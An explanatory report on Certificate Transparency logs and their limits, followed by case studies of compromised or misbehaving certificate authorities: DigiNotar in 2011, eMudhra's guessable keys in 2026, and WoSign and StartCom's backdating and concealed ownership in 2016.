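The original logs became expensive to run as the number of certificates grew. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that by 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. Let's Encrypt's logs cost nearly a million dollars a year. Each held six months' worth of certificates in a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and people trying to download everything sometimes overloaded it. When Let's Encrypt limited downloads to prevent this, monitors took longer to find new certificates.

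In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed storing the tree in ordinary files, called tiles, of 256 entries each. CAs submit certificates as before, but monitors download files that never change once full. Servers can compress these files and keep copies near the people who want them, without looking up a separate answer for each request. Valsorda estimated that his own log, which runs on a single server, costs about $10,000 a year.

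Static logs can also remove the merge delay. Let's Encrypt's software adds the certificate to the tree before it returns an SCT, so the operator cannot miss the deadline for publishing it. Chrome allows static logs a delay of at most one minute.

Google introduced the design cautiously. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept SCTs from static logs starting in March 2025, as long as at least one SCT on each certificate came from a log using the older design. That November, in *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping this condition because major monitors had added support for static logs, and Google's policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt shut down its older logs on February 28, 2026.

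MerkleMap, a service that monitors the logs, disagreed with the change. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* puts the cost of an older log at $100,000 to $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud and below $20,000 on dedicated hardware. If that is right, much of Let's Encrypt's bill came from how it hosted its logs. MerkleMap also refuses to read static logs, so its results omit any certificate that appears only in those logs. A domain owner who relies on such a service may not realise that its coverage has shrunk.

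Quantum computers may force a bigger redesign. Signatures that resist them are much larger than today's, and each signed certificate timestamp (SCT) adds a signature to the certificate. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues (2025) propose building public logging into the certificate itself, which would let up-to-date browsers do without many of these signatures. Google announced a Chrome program for quantum-safe certificates in February 2026, citing the same size problem (*Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*).

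### Logs that show different people different versions

A dishonest log operator could sign an SCT and then never publish the certificate. It could also keep two versions of the log, and show the one with a false certificate to the people under attack and the one without it to monitors. Each version would have valid proofs, so a monitor that checked only its own copy would find nothing wrong.

Laurie and colleagues expected participants to catch this by "gossiping", or exchanging signed tree heads. Two conflicting tree heads signed by the same operator would prove that it had cheated. Laurie and colleagues left the details to a later document, but it expired as a draft in 2018 and gossip never became part of browsers.

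Browsers could instead request an inclusion proof for each certificate they see, but the request would tell the log's operator which website the user was visiting, and no major browser makes it. Chrome has a partial substitute called SCT auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates and SCTs they encounter, and Google checks whether the certificates are in the logs. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google also tests whether logs are "consistent from every point of view" before and after accepting them.

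*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) examines what these arrangements guarantee when some participants are dishonest. The study uses Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist within the model. The model's rules describe what CAs, log operators, monitors and browsers do. The attacker in the model controls the network and can take over participants, but cannot break the cryptography.

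The study examines whether, when a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone responsible without blaming anyone innocent. Treitz calls this accountability. The model doesn't cover what happens to the guilty party afterwards.

| System | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify the responsible CA |
|---|---|
| CT alone | The logs and the monitor |
| CT with gossip | The logs and the monitor |
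| CT with SCT auditing | The monitor |
| CT with SCT auditing and signed receipts from the monitor | Neither the logs nor the monitor |

When the logs are honest, CT works as its designers intended. A false certificate appears in a public log, a monitor compares it with what the domain owner requested, and the signatures in its chain identify the CA that issued it.

If log operators are dishonest, the CA can escape detection. It issues a false certificate, and the operators supply SCTs but hide the entry from the monitor. The browser accepts the certificate, and the monitor sees nothing to investigate. Because browsers require SCTs from two operators, both would have to cooperate or fall under an attacker's control. Chrome and Firefox each trust seven operators and Safari trusts eight, so the security of CT currently depends on no two of them colluding.

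Gossip would expose a log operator that kept two versions of its log, but it would not identify the CA. A tree head contains the root of the tree and the operator's signature, not the certificates or the CA's signatures. The monitor would learn that an entry was missing, but not which CA had issued the certificate or whether it was false.

SCT auditing works better because the browser sends the certificate itself. The monitor can use the CA's signature to identify the CA and the missing entry to identify the log operators. But this guarantee covers only the certificates that browsers actually send. If each browser has a probability p of sending a false certificate for auditing, and n browsers receive one, the chance that at least one sends it is:

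1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, an attack on 300 browsers would have a 95% chance of leading to an audit, but an attack on 10 would have less than a 10% chance. Auditing is therefore a much better defence against mass interception than against an attack on a few journalists. It does not protect people who use other browsers.

The system also requires users to trust Google, which receives the sample, runs some of the logs and decides which logs Chrome accepts. Treitz's receipts would help keep such a monitor honest. The monitor would sign a statement of which version of a log it had seen, and a domain owner who later found a false certificate could use the statement to show that the monitor had ignored the certificate. This is a sketch to test the idea, and nobody has turned it into a full proposal.

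The results show what is possible under the model's assumptions, but they don't measure how likely log operators are to collude. The model leaves out revocation and assumes that the domain owner has told the monitor which certificates are genuine. In practice, honest monitors that miss some certificates may be a more common problem than collusion.

### Monitors that miss certificates

Few domain owners can read the logs themselves. In 2018 a monitor had to download at least 28 GB a day to keep up with a minimal set of logs, according to Li and colleagues. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of new records then grew from about 6 million a day to 15 million by 2022. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) had already linked the burden of reading the logs to the rise of services that watch them on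 domain owners' behalf and send alerts.

Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018 by asking for all unexpired certificates for 1,000 popular websites. No complete list existed for comparison, so the researchers combined all five sets of answers and counted what each service lacked. Censys did best but missed 12.6% of the certificates. SSLMate missed 47.1% and Google's service missed 52.3%.

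Some of these figures are doubtful. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem, SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, replied that the problem was largely in the study. He said the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and had counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate returned the matching final certificates instead. The researchers corrected some errors before publication, but Ayer argued that their method of matching precertificates to certificates was still wrong. He said they never produced a certificate that browsers would accept and that SSLMate had missed.

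Ayer has a commercial interest in the answer, but a smaller test in the same study supports him. Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and checked whether each service returned them. SSLMate, Censys, Google and the free service crt.sh returned all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's service was still missing 21 about four weeks later. This test is better evidence than the larger one because the researchers knew which certificates each service should return. It suggests that a domain owner's protection depended heavily on which service they used.

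Sun and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, found more specific faults. In early 2020 they compared the results from six monitors for 4,000 randomly chosen domains over 52 days and identified 14 potential flaws. One service, Entrust Search, treated capital and lower-case letters as different, although browsers do not. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for "www.facebook.com" would have missed it even though it was properly logged.

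CT has no built-in way to check monitors. Sun and colleagues propose "watchers" that regularly send the same searches to several monitors and investigate any differences in the results. A domain owner can get some of the same benefit by using two monitors, though both could miss the same certificate.

### Logs that fail

Log operators can break their commitments without being dishonest. Of the 88 logs that Li and colleagues found in 2018, 19 had stopped running. Chrome's list contained 32 logs, six of which Google had already disqualified. Aas reports that several important logs had failed to publish certificates within the maximum merge delay, which is enough for browsers to stop trusting a log.

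When certificates must carry SCTs from several logs, a website's certificate can keep working after one of its logs fails, and monitors can look for it in the others. Chrome's security staff run automatic checks on the logs and aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours, according to slides published on transparency.dev.

Shutting down an old log can also cause problems. In January 2026, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that operators had shut down logs before Chrome formally retired them, so Chrome might accept a certificate based on SCTs from logs that monitors could no longer read. The participant did not consider the latest shutdown an emergency, but asked for better coordination before Let's Encrypt closed its older logs in February.

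### Publicity and delay

Domain names can reveal information their owners want to keep private. A company that gets a certificate for the website of an unannounced product publishes the product's name in the log, and the names of internal servers can help an attacker choose a target. The log's operator cannot later delete an entry to protect someone's privacy without breaking the log's proofs.

Organisations can use a private CA, but the public's browsers will not trust its certificates. DigiCert used to let customers keep publicly trusted certificates out of the logs, but it ended that option on June 1, 2026, even for test certificates.

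CT also gives a warning only after the CA has signed the precertificate, and usually after the final certificate is ready to use. The merge delay on older logs could be as long as a day, and monitors need more time to process the entry. The domain owner then has to read the alert, recognise the certificate as false and ask the CA to revoke it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledged that the owner might never look and that the CA might refuse. Even if the CA revokes the certificate, weak revocation checks may let an attacker keep using it until it expires or the browser maker blocks it.

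## DigiNotar (2011) and eMudhra (2026), two compromised authorities

DigiNotar and eMudhra both lost control over who could issue web certificates in their names. In 2011 an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), and used them to issue false certificates. In 2025 eMudhra, an Indian CA, created signing keys that anyone could work out from public files, and nobody reported the keys until October 2026. Public certificate logs did not exist in 2011, but all the main browsers required them by 2026, so comparing the two cases shows fairly directly what logging changed.

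### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar sold ordinary website certificates and issued certificates for the Dutch government. The accounting firm PwC had certified DigiNotar under a European standard for CAs, and browser makers had accepted the certification.

The Dutch security company Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, found conditions that are hard to reconcile with a clean audit. DigiNotar ran outdated software on its public web servers, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. The CA servers were physically well protected, but anyone on DigiNotar's management network could reach them. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them, and that password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

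The intruder controlled DigiNotar's public web servers by June 17, 2011. On July 10 the intruder issued the first working false certificate, which covered every address directly under google.com. Over the next ten days the intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, for names including Facebook, Skype and the CIA. Fox-IT could give only a minimum because DigiNotar kept many of its records on servers the intruder controlled.

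DigiNotar noticed some of the false certificates on July 19. It revoked the ones it found and hired a security firm, but it did not tell the browser makers or the public. It also missed the Google certificate. When browsers checked that certificate with DigiNotar's revocation service, the service returned "good", because it did so for any certificate DigiNotar had not marked as revoked, even one missing from DigiNotar's own records.

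### A warning in Chrome

In late August, an internet user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a certificate warning for Gmail. Only months earlier, Google had built into Chrome a short list of the keys it allowed for its own websites, and DigiNotar's was not on it. Other browsers accepted the certificate without a warning.

Someone had been intercepting Iranians' connections to Google. Fox-IT could estimate the scale because many browsers had checked the false certificate with DigiNotar's revocation service. These checks came from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, and rose sharply from August 4. The interceptor could read a victim's email and steal the login details needed to get back into the account later.

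The discovery depended heavily on luck. Chrome's list covered only a few websites, so the same attack on most of the other names would have triggered no browser warning. DigiNotar admitted the break-in about six weeks after first noticing that something was wrong, and only after the Google certificate had become public.

### The Dutch government's certificates

Browser makers began blocking DigiNotar within about two days of the forum post. Mozilla and Google at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's root, because the government vouched for them. Then Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the servers that issued these certificates. The firm saw no sign of a false government certificate but could not rule one out.

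On the night of September 2, the Dutch interior minister announced at a press conference that the government could no longer guarantee the security of its websites. Officials took over DigiNotar's operations. The tax authority and DigiD, the login system for public services, depended on DigiNotar certificates, and agencies also used them to connect government computers to one another. All of these certificates had to be replaced quickly. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update blocking DigiNotar by a week in the Netherlands. The delay kept websites working, but it left Dutch Windows users relying on a CA that the government no longer trusted.

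DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20, less than a month after the forum post.

### eMudhra's guessable keys

As far as anyone knows, nobody broke into eMudhra. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026), by the developer of a tool that looks for insecure keys, calls the incident the first full compromise of private keys able to issue trusted web certificates. The DigiNotar intruder had to work through DigiNotar's own machines, but anyone who worked out an eMudhra key could issue certificates on their own computer.

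The keys belonged to eight intermediate certificates. Six could issue website certificates, and two could issue code-signing certificates, which identify a software publisher. According to MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*, eMudhra created all eight on April 30, 2025, at a key generation ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA makes its keys.

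For the type of key that eMudhra used, the private key is a whole number, d, and the public key, which appears in the certificate, is d × G. G is a fixed, publicly known point on a mathematical curve, and d × G means d copies of G added together under the curve's rules. Computing d × G from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from d × G if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 2^384 possibilities, a number 116 digits long.

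eMudhra's eight values of d were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Finding them takes three steps:

1. Read the public key from the certificate.
2. Compute G, then G + G, then G + G + G, and so on.
3. Stop when the result matches the public key. The number of copies of G is the private key.

This takes at most 255 attempts. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reports that Helme later had an AI agent repeat the work from a single prompt.

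*How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) summarises the explanation of the cause that eMudhra gave on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. On the day of the ceremony, staff ran a modified version of the usual process to test moving keys to other data centres. A bug in the test produced a second, weak set of keys with almost the same names as the proper ones, and the weak keys ended up in the certificates.

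### Missed chances in 2025

Several people came close to finding the fault long before October 2026. The first was at Sectigo, another CA, which had cross-signed all eight keys in May 2025 without noticing how weak they were. A cross-signature is a second certificate for the same key, issued under another CA's root, so software that trusts that CA will also accept the key.

A CA regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked. Anyone can check the signature using the public key in the CA's certificate. On May 29, 2025, eMudhra published lists for the six website intermediates with signatures that failed this check. Sectigo emailed eMudhra on June 3, but eMudhra's filters quarantined the message. A second email got through two days later, and eMudhra published corrected lists the next morning.

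In its 2025 incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, eMudhra said that staff had selected the wrong key by hand and had since signed the lists with "the appropriate private key". It promised to automate the process and check every signature before publication. Mozilla closed the report in July.

eMudhra's later account, as shenetworks relays it, gives these events a different meaning. eMudhra had first signed the lists with the strong keys, which should have been the ones in the certificates. When the signatures failed, it signed the lists again with the weak keys, and they passed. The failed check was evidence that eMudhra had the wrong keys in its certificates, and the repair removed that evidence. The new automated check would not have helped either, because a signature made with the number 4 is perfectly valid if the certificate contains the matching public key. Nobody in the Bugzilla thread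 asked why a second set of keys existed.

Mozilla's Bugzilla tracker already held another eMudhra report from that spring. According to that report, eMudhra generated an issuing certificate on April 30, 2025 but published it in the Common CA Database (CCADB) on May 9, two days late. The rules were strict enough to catch a two-day filing delay, but they did not require anyone to test the key in the certificate.

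But volunteers were testing keys. Hanno regularly ran his tool, badkeys, on all the certificates in the CCADB. In November 2025 a contributor proposed checking for elliptic curve keys with small private values, the flaw in eMudhra's keys. Hanno agreed and wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16. If he had added its output to the tool's blocklist, the next scheduled scan would have found the key whose private value was 4. He held off because he wanted a more elegant method that would cover larger values, and then he got busy with other work.

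The certificates were therefore public for nearly 18 months without anyone finding this fault, although at least one person was scanning them for faults. Nobody at eMudhra, Sectigo or the root programs had the job of running the check that would have found it. Publishing a record of AI evaluations would carry the same risk, because the record helps only if someone runs the right check on it.

### What the auditors had checked

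Neither Mozilla nor Google said in its announcements what eMudhra's auditors had certified about the April 2025 ceremony. Audits must be yearly and leave no gap, so a report covering that date would have been due well before October 2026. eMudhra stayed on the browsers' lists throughout, so whatever the auditors wrote did not lead anyone to discover the weak keys.

The auditors may never have watched the key generation ceremony. Under the Baseline Requirements, the industry rules for CAs, an auditor must report on how a CA generated a root key. For an intermediate under the CA's own root, the rules only recommend that an auditor witness the process. The stricter rule also covers intermediates under another company's root, so it arguably applied once Sectigo had cross-signed the keys.

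An auditor in the room might still have missed the fault. Auditors usually confirm that staff follow the written script, and here the script contained the bug. Helme points out that the finished certificates look normal, because a public key made from the number 4 is a valid point on the curve and passes every structural check. A good auditor could have asked why the script differed from the usual one, or why the equipment held two sets of keys. The confidential audit reports that Mozilla plans to require should at least let Mozilla find out whether an auditor asked such questions.

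DigiNotar passed its audits despite weaknesses that a competent security tester would have found in a day or two. eMudhra's fault was much narrower and much easier to test for.

### Three hours on a Saturday

A researcher who called himself Wayne told the root programs about the keys on Saturday, October 17, 2026. He had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys. The disclosure website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) offers the signatures for download, with instructions for checking them.

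Only someone with the private keys could have made those signatures, so the root programs did not need to trust Wayne or wait for eMudhra to respond. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) puts the report to Chrome at 18:05 UTC. Chrome had blocked the six website intermediates by 19:45, according to MK. Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received its report at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates at 22:59. Complaints about AI evaluators will seldom come with proof this strong, so whoever acts on them will usually have to hear the evaluator's side first.

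| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Chrome and Firefox block the intermediates |
| October 18 | eMudhra revokes them |
| October 19 | Apple blocks them, and Sectigo revokes its cross-signed copies |
| October 20 | Microsoft blocks them, and Mozilla removes the eMudhra root above them from the list that it shares with other software |
| October 22 | eMudhra announces that it will stop issuing website certificates |
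| November 16 | Last day on which a new certificate under eMudhra's remaining root can enter a log and still work in Chrome |

Chrome and Firefox receive a list of blocked certificates from their makers in the background, so users did not have to install anything or restart. Google blocked the keys themselves, which also covered Sectigo's copies.

The order of these steps mattered more for code signing than for website certificates. Public certificate logs record website certificates, so they can't show whether anyone used the other two keys to sign malware. Attackers would benefit most from such a signature on Windows, and Microsoft acted three days after the report.

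### Software that missed the decision

Much software other than browsers also makes secure connections. Programs download updates, servers fetch data from other servers, and phone apps contact their makers' servers. Helme gives three reasons why most of this software was in a worse position than Chrome. It relies on a list of trusted roots stored on the device, does not check by default whether a CA has revoked a certificate, and does not require signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), the proof that a certificate is in a public log.

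The third point limits what anyone can conclude from the logs. Neither Google nor the disclosure website found a website certificate under the eight intermediates in the logs. A forged certificate without SCTs would not have worked in Chrome, Safari or an up-to-date desktop Firefox, so the absence of logged certificates is good evidence that nobody used the keys against these browsers' users. Desktop Firefox users had only recently gained this protection, since Firefox began enforcing logging less than three months before eMudhra created the keys. However, curl, a common download program, would have accepted a forged certificate that was never logged, so an attack on curl users could have left no public trace.

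Using a forged certificate also requires a way to intercept the victim's connection, for instance by controlling a Wi-Fi network or an internet provider. That rules out most criminals but not a government. Helme's examples show why the attack could still be worthwhile. Many developers install tools by downloading and running a script without checking a signature on the script itself. Automated build servers fetch other people's code all day and store the passwords to a company's systems. An attacker who could impersonate the download site would get their own code running on the developer's computer or the build server.

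The eMudhra decision took effect in such software only after an update. Maintainers of Linux distributions and programming languages such as Go, Python and Node.js issued new versions within days. The disclosure website still listed the fixes for the operating system FreeBSD and the JavaScript tool Bun as pending. Updates also have to reach the machines that need them, and many devices and packaged applications carry a copy of the trust list that nobody has updated for years. Even Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had systems that trusted the certificates, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

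Many of these copies come from Mozilla's trust list, so Mozilla removed the eMudhra root from it. Jackson explained that Firefox itself did not need the removal because it had already blocked the intermediates. Software that could not block a single intermediate had to drop the whole root, and could then no longer connect to legitimate servers whose certificates depended on it. Sectigo's cross-signatures added to the difficulty, because a program that trusted the relevant Sectigo root would accept a forged certificate even if eMudhra's root had never been on its trust list.

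By acting quickly, the browser makers also revealed the secret. Maintainers of other software got a private warning on October 19. The same day Hanno, following up rumours, looked at Chrome's public blocklist, saw eMudhra's keys on it and soon worked out what was wrong with them. An attacker could have done the same before the other software was fixed. Browser makers could have avoided this by waiting until everyone was ready, but that would have left their own users unprotected for another two or three days.

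### eMudhra's exit and the open questions

eMudhra (2026) announced on October 22 that its board had decided to withdraw "voluntarily" from the business of website certificates. By then Mozilla had removed one of its roots, and Google had announced that it would do the same and was reviewing the other. The business brought in about 1% of revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). The chairman cited rising costs, competition from free certificates and attention on social media that he considered out of proportion to the unit's size. The market was less relaxed, and eMudhra's shares fell 40% in two days. Its other products, such as electronic signatures, also depend on customers believing that it can look after a key.

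eMudhra's defence was that it had revoked the affected CAs within 14 hours of discovery and that none of them had issued a certificate to a customer. Both points seem to be true. But the 14 hours began when an outsider wrote in, after the keys had been open to anyone for more than 17 months.

The root programs wanted to know whether eMudhra had made other weak keys. *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (Chrome Root Program, 2026) says that eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys in a way that convincingly ruled out a wider risk. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root if their earliest SCT was dated after November 16. Older certificates would keep working.

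The cut-off deals with the risk quite well, though it looks lenient towards a company that had not answered the main question. If eMudhra has another weak key under that root, a forger who uses it now will get an SCT with a current date, and Chrome will reject the certificate. The certificates that Chrome still accepts are already in public logs, where domain owners can look for any they did not request. Software that does not read SCTs cannot apply a cut-off like this and has to either keep the root or drop it.

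iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft was withdrawing its trust. The Indian government ordered an investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026). India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use of the keys by October 21. On October 30, webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reported that eMudhra had appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an independent external reviewer. eMudhra chose the reviewer itself, as CAs choose their auditors, so outsiders will learn mainly what eMudhra lets KPMG publish. The main incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla was still open on November 10.

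eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, and some Indian government websites did not replace theirs in time. Firefox users reported that they could not load tec.gov.in, the site of the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, or udyamregistration.gov.in, where small businesses register with the government. Mozilla Bugzilla lists both complaints as duplicates of the eMudhra incident. They show that some public services broke, but not how many or for how long. Nothing suggests that the disruption was as large as in the Netherlands, where the state had run its own certificate scheme through DigiNotar, so distrusting DigiNotar also affected the login system that citizens used for other government services.

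### Detection before and after public logs

| | DigiNotar | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the compromise | June 17, 2011 | April 30, 2025 |
| Time until the public knew | About ten weeks | Nearly 18 months |
| Who exposed it | A Gmail user in Iran, helped by a check in Chrome | A researcher who tested public keys |
| What the CA knew beforehand | It had found false certificates and kept quiet | It had seen signatures fail and misread the reason |
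| Known false certificates | At least 531 | None |
| Known victims | People at about 300,000 internet addresses | None |

The eMudhra compromise lasted much longer than DigiNotar's, despite public logs. The logs record certificates, so a stolen or guessable key leaves no trace in them until someone uses it to issue one. An attack on real people exposed DigiNotar's compromise, while a test exposed eMudhra's. Without Wayne, eMudhra's keys might have stayed in place for years.

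Logging made the biggest difference to what people could find out afterwards. In 2011 Fox-IT had to piece together a list of the false certificates from damaged records on servers the intruder had controlled, and could never complete it. That uncertainty was one reason the Dutch government had to give up certificates that may have been sound. In 2026 anyone could search the logs and see within minutes that the logs contained no certificates from the eight intermediates. This evidence did not come from eMudhra, and eMudhra could not have altered it.

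It is harder to tell whether logging also deterred an attack. Someone may have found the weak keys but given up because Chrome wouldn't accept a forged certificate unless it appeared in a public log. It is also possible that nobody found the keys before Wayne. The logs would look the same in either case, or if someone had quietly used the keys against software that ignores the logs.

The likely effect of logging is clearer for DigiNotar. The intruder issued the Google certificate on July 10, but the heavy interception in Iran started only on August 4. If browsers had required SCTs, the certificate would normally have appeared in a public log within a day. Google would then have had more than three weeks to notice a certificate for its own domain from a CA it did not use. DigiNotar could not have stayed silent for long, since the owners of the other domains could also have found their names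 in the logs. Some of them would not have been looking, but Google's monitoring alone would have been enough to detect an attack on this scale.

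## WoSign and StartCom (2016), concealment and a rejected auditor

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority (CA), always kept control of its keys, but its own staff issued certificates that broke the rules, and its chief executive, Richard Wang, misled browser makers about it. WoSign had also quietly bought StartCom, an Israeli CA. Many small websites used the two companies because they offered free certificates.

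On August 17, 2016, the software-hosting site GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of its domains without permission. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) describes the investigation that followed as a public collaboration with Mozilla and the security community. Gervase Markham led it for Mozilla. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists 13 confirmed or suspected problems, with WoSign's reply to each. Mozilla cleared WoSign of blame for one because an attacker had briefly controlled the domain and could have passed any CA's check.

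### Certificates without proof of control

Two flaws let people get certificates for domains they did not control. The first was that, from January to April 2015, WoSign let applicants for free certificates choose the port used for the domain check. Ports are the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and websites normally use 80 and 443. On a shared computer, only an administrator can open low-numbered ports like these, but any user can open a high one. A researcher opened a port above 50,000 and got a certificate for a university.

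WoSign said it had issued 72 certificates this way. A participant in the public discussion replied that his own certificate was missing from the list. Wang then conceded that WoSign's system had not recorded which port it used, so he could not guarantee that the list was complete.

The second, worse flaw let an applicant who had passed the check for one domain add any other domain to the order. Stephen Schrauger found it by accident in June 2015, when he was ordering a certificate for med.ucf.edu and mistakenly asked for www.ucf.edu as well, which WoSign approved. To test the problem, he used his personal page on GitHub to get certificates for github.com itself.

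WoSign noticed the GitHub certificates the next day because "github" was on its list of high-value names. It revoked them, but nobody looked for the cause. The flaw remained until an unrelated update fixed it in August, and the university's certificate was still valid almost a year later. WoSign (2016) eventually counted 33 certificates from this flaw and a related one, which gave anyone who controlled a subdomain a certificate for the whole domain.

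Mozilla's policy required WoSign to report both flaws, but WoSign reported neither. Google had known about the port problem since April 2015, when it passed the complaint to WoSign, but Mozilla did not hear of it until 2016.

### The certificates dated December 20

WoSign could present these flaws as bugs. It was much harder to explain why its certificates carried false dates.

A CA signs a certificate by signing a hash of it. By 2015 the hash function SHA-1 had become too weak for this. An attacker who could construct two certificates with the same SHA-1 hash could get a CA to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other. Industry rules therefore banned new SHA-1 certificates from January 1, 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate whose start date fell after the deadline. But the CA writes the start date, so it could issue a certificate in 2016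 and date it 2015.

Some companies still wanted SHA-1 certificates because their old equipment accepted nothing else, and they could get them legitimately by asking for an exception. The payment company WorldPay did so in February 2016, and after a public discussion the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue the certificates. Wang attended the industry meeting where the request was discussed.

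Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the investigators' final report, identified 62 WoSign certificates that looked backdated. All of them had a start date of December 20, 2015, in China. The evidence came mostly from public records of certificates:

- **The calendar.** WoSign's staff apparently approved this type of certificate by hand, because the start times fell almost entirely within Chinese office hours, with a visible dip for lunch. December 20 was a Sunday, and the 62 start times were spread across all 24 hours. That is what one would expect if software had changed the date and left the time of day alone.
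- **The log timestamps.** Six of the certificates contained signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), which a CA obtains before it signs the final certificate. The SCTs were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates, and three of them were from January 2016. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind, and in all the others the gap was at most 51 hours.
- **A researcher's experiment.** In July 2016 a researcher changed one value in a request to StartCom's automated service. He received two SHA-1 certificates signed by WoSign and dated December 20, which suggested that the date was written into the software.

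The signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) were the only cryptographic proof, and they existed because Chrome already required logging for certificates that verified a company's identity. The other 56 certificates contained no SCTs, so Mozilla had to argue from the pattern.

Two more certificates that StartCom issued to the Australian payment company Tyro made the pattern much harder to dismiss. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate was due to expire on June 7, 2016, and its usual supplier could offer only a replacement using the newer SHA-256. On June 8, a SHA-1 certificate from StartCom for Tyro, dated December 20, 2015, appeared in a public log. If the date was genuine, Tyro had gone to a CA it had never used, six months early, on a day when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. It would also have left the new certificate unused until the old one expired.

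Participants in the discussion of *WoSign and StartCom* (Markham, 2016) found further evidence. Days before its old certificate expired, Tyro had warned shops that the new one would not work with older versions of Windows XP. Tyro would hardly have needed to give that warning if it had owned a suitable SHA-1 certificate since December.

In its September report, WoSign admitted that eight of the 62 certificates were faulty, blamed delays and bugs, and insisted that the rest dated from 2015. In October, after Mozilla had published the Tyro evidence, WoSign admitted to 64 backdated certificates. Bugs had caused some, but staff had issued others deliberately, and Wang had approved the ones for Tyro.

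StartCom's new chief executive, Iñigo Barreira, argued that backdating was bad practice but had not endangered anyone. Another participant, Nick Lamb, answered that an attacker exploiting SHA-1 might have turned one of these signatures into a working CA certificate. Under the exceptions process, outsiders could inspect a certificate for signs of such an attack before the CA signed it. By backdating, WoSign exposed everyone to this risk without telling them. Lamb's argument is stronger, even though no such attack came to light.

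### The purchase of StartCom

Mozilla requires a CA to report a change of ownership. Markham (2016), in *WoSign’s Ownership of StartCom*, traced the sale through company registers in three places. In August 2015 someone had set up two new companies, both called StartCom CA Ltd, in Hong Kong and the UK. Around November 1, the Israeli company's 15 shareholders transferred all their shares to the UK company. The result was a simple chain:

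WoSign → StartCom Hong Kong → StartCom UK → StartCom Israel

Each company owned 100% of the next. Wang was WoSign's chief executive and a director of all three StartCom companies. Anyone could have looked this up, in some cases for a small fee, though Mozilla also asked a Hebrew-speaking lawyer to confirm the Israeli records.

When Mozilla asked about the relationship in February 2016, Wang denied any change in legal ownership. He described the UK company as one of StartCom's shareholders, although it was the only one. A former StartCom employee tried to draw attention to the sale, and StartCom threatened legal action. Even after Markham published the filings, Wang said the transaction was unfinished.

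The certificates showed that WoSign had taken over StartCom's operations too. WoSign's serial numbers, written in hexadecimal, always began with a digit from 1 to 6. StartCom's serial numbers took on this quirk on December 18, 2015, during the upgrade. Before then, StartCom had issued fewer certificates on Fridays and Saturdays, the Israeli weekend. Afterwards it issued fewer on Saturdays and Sundays. While the website was closed, StartCom also issued three certificates for Wang's personal blog.

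The CA/Browser Forum allows one vote per corporate group, but the concealment let WoSign and StartCom both vote on seven ballots after the sale. The extra votes did not change any results. Hidden ownership could also have weakened a sanction, since WoSign could have moved its customers to StartCom if browsers had punished only WoSign.

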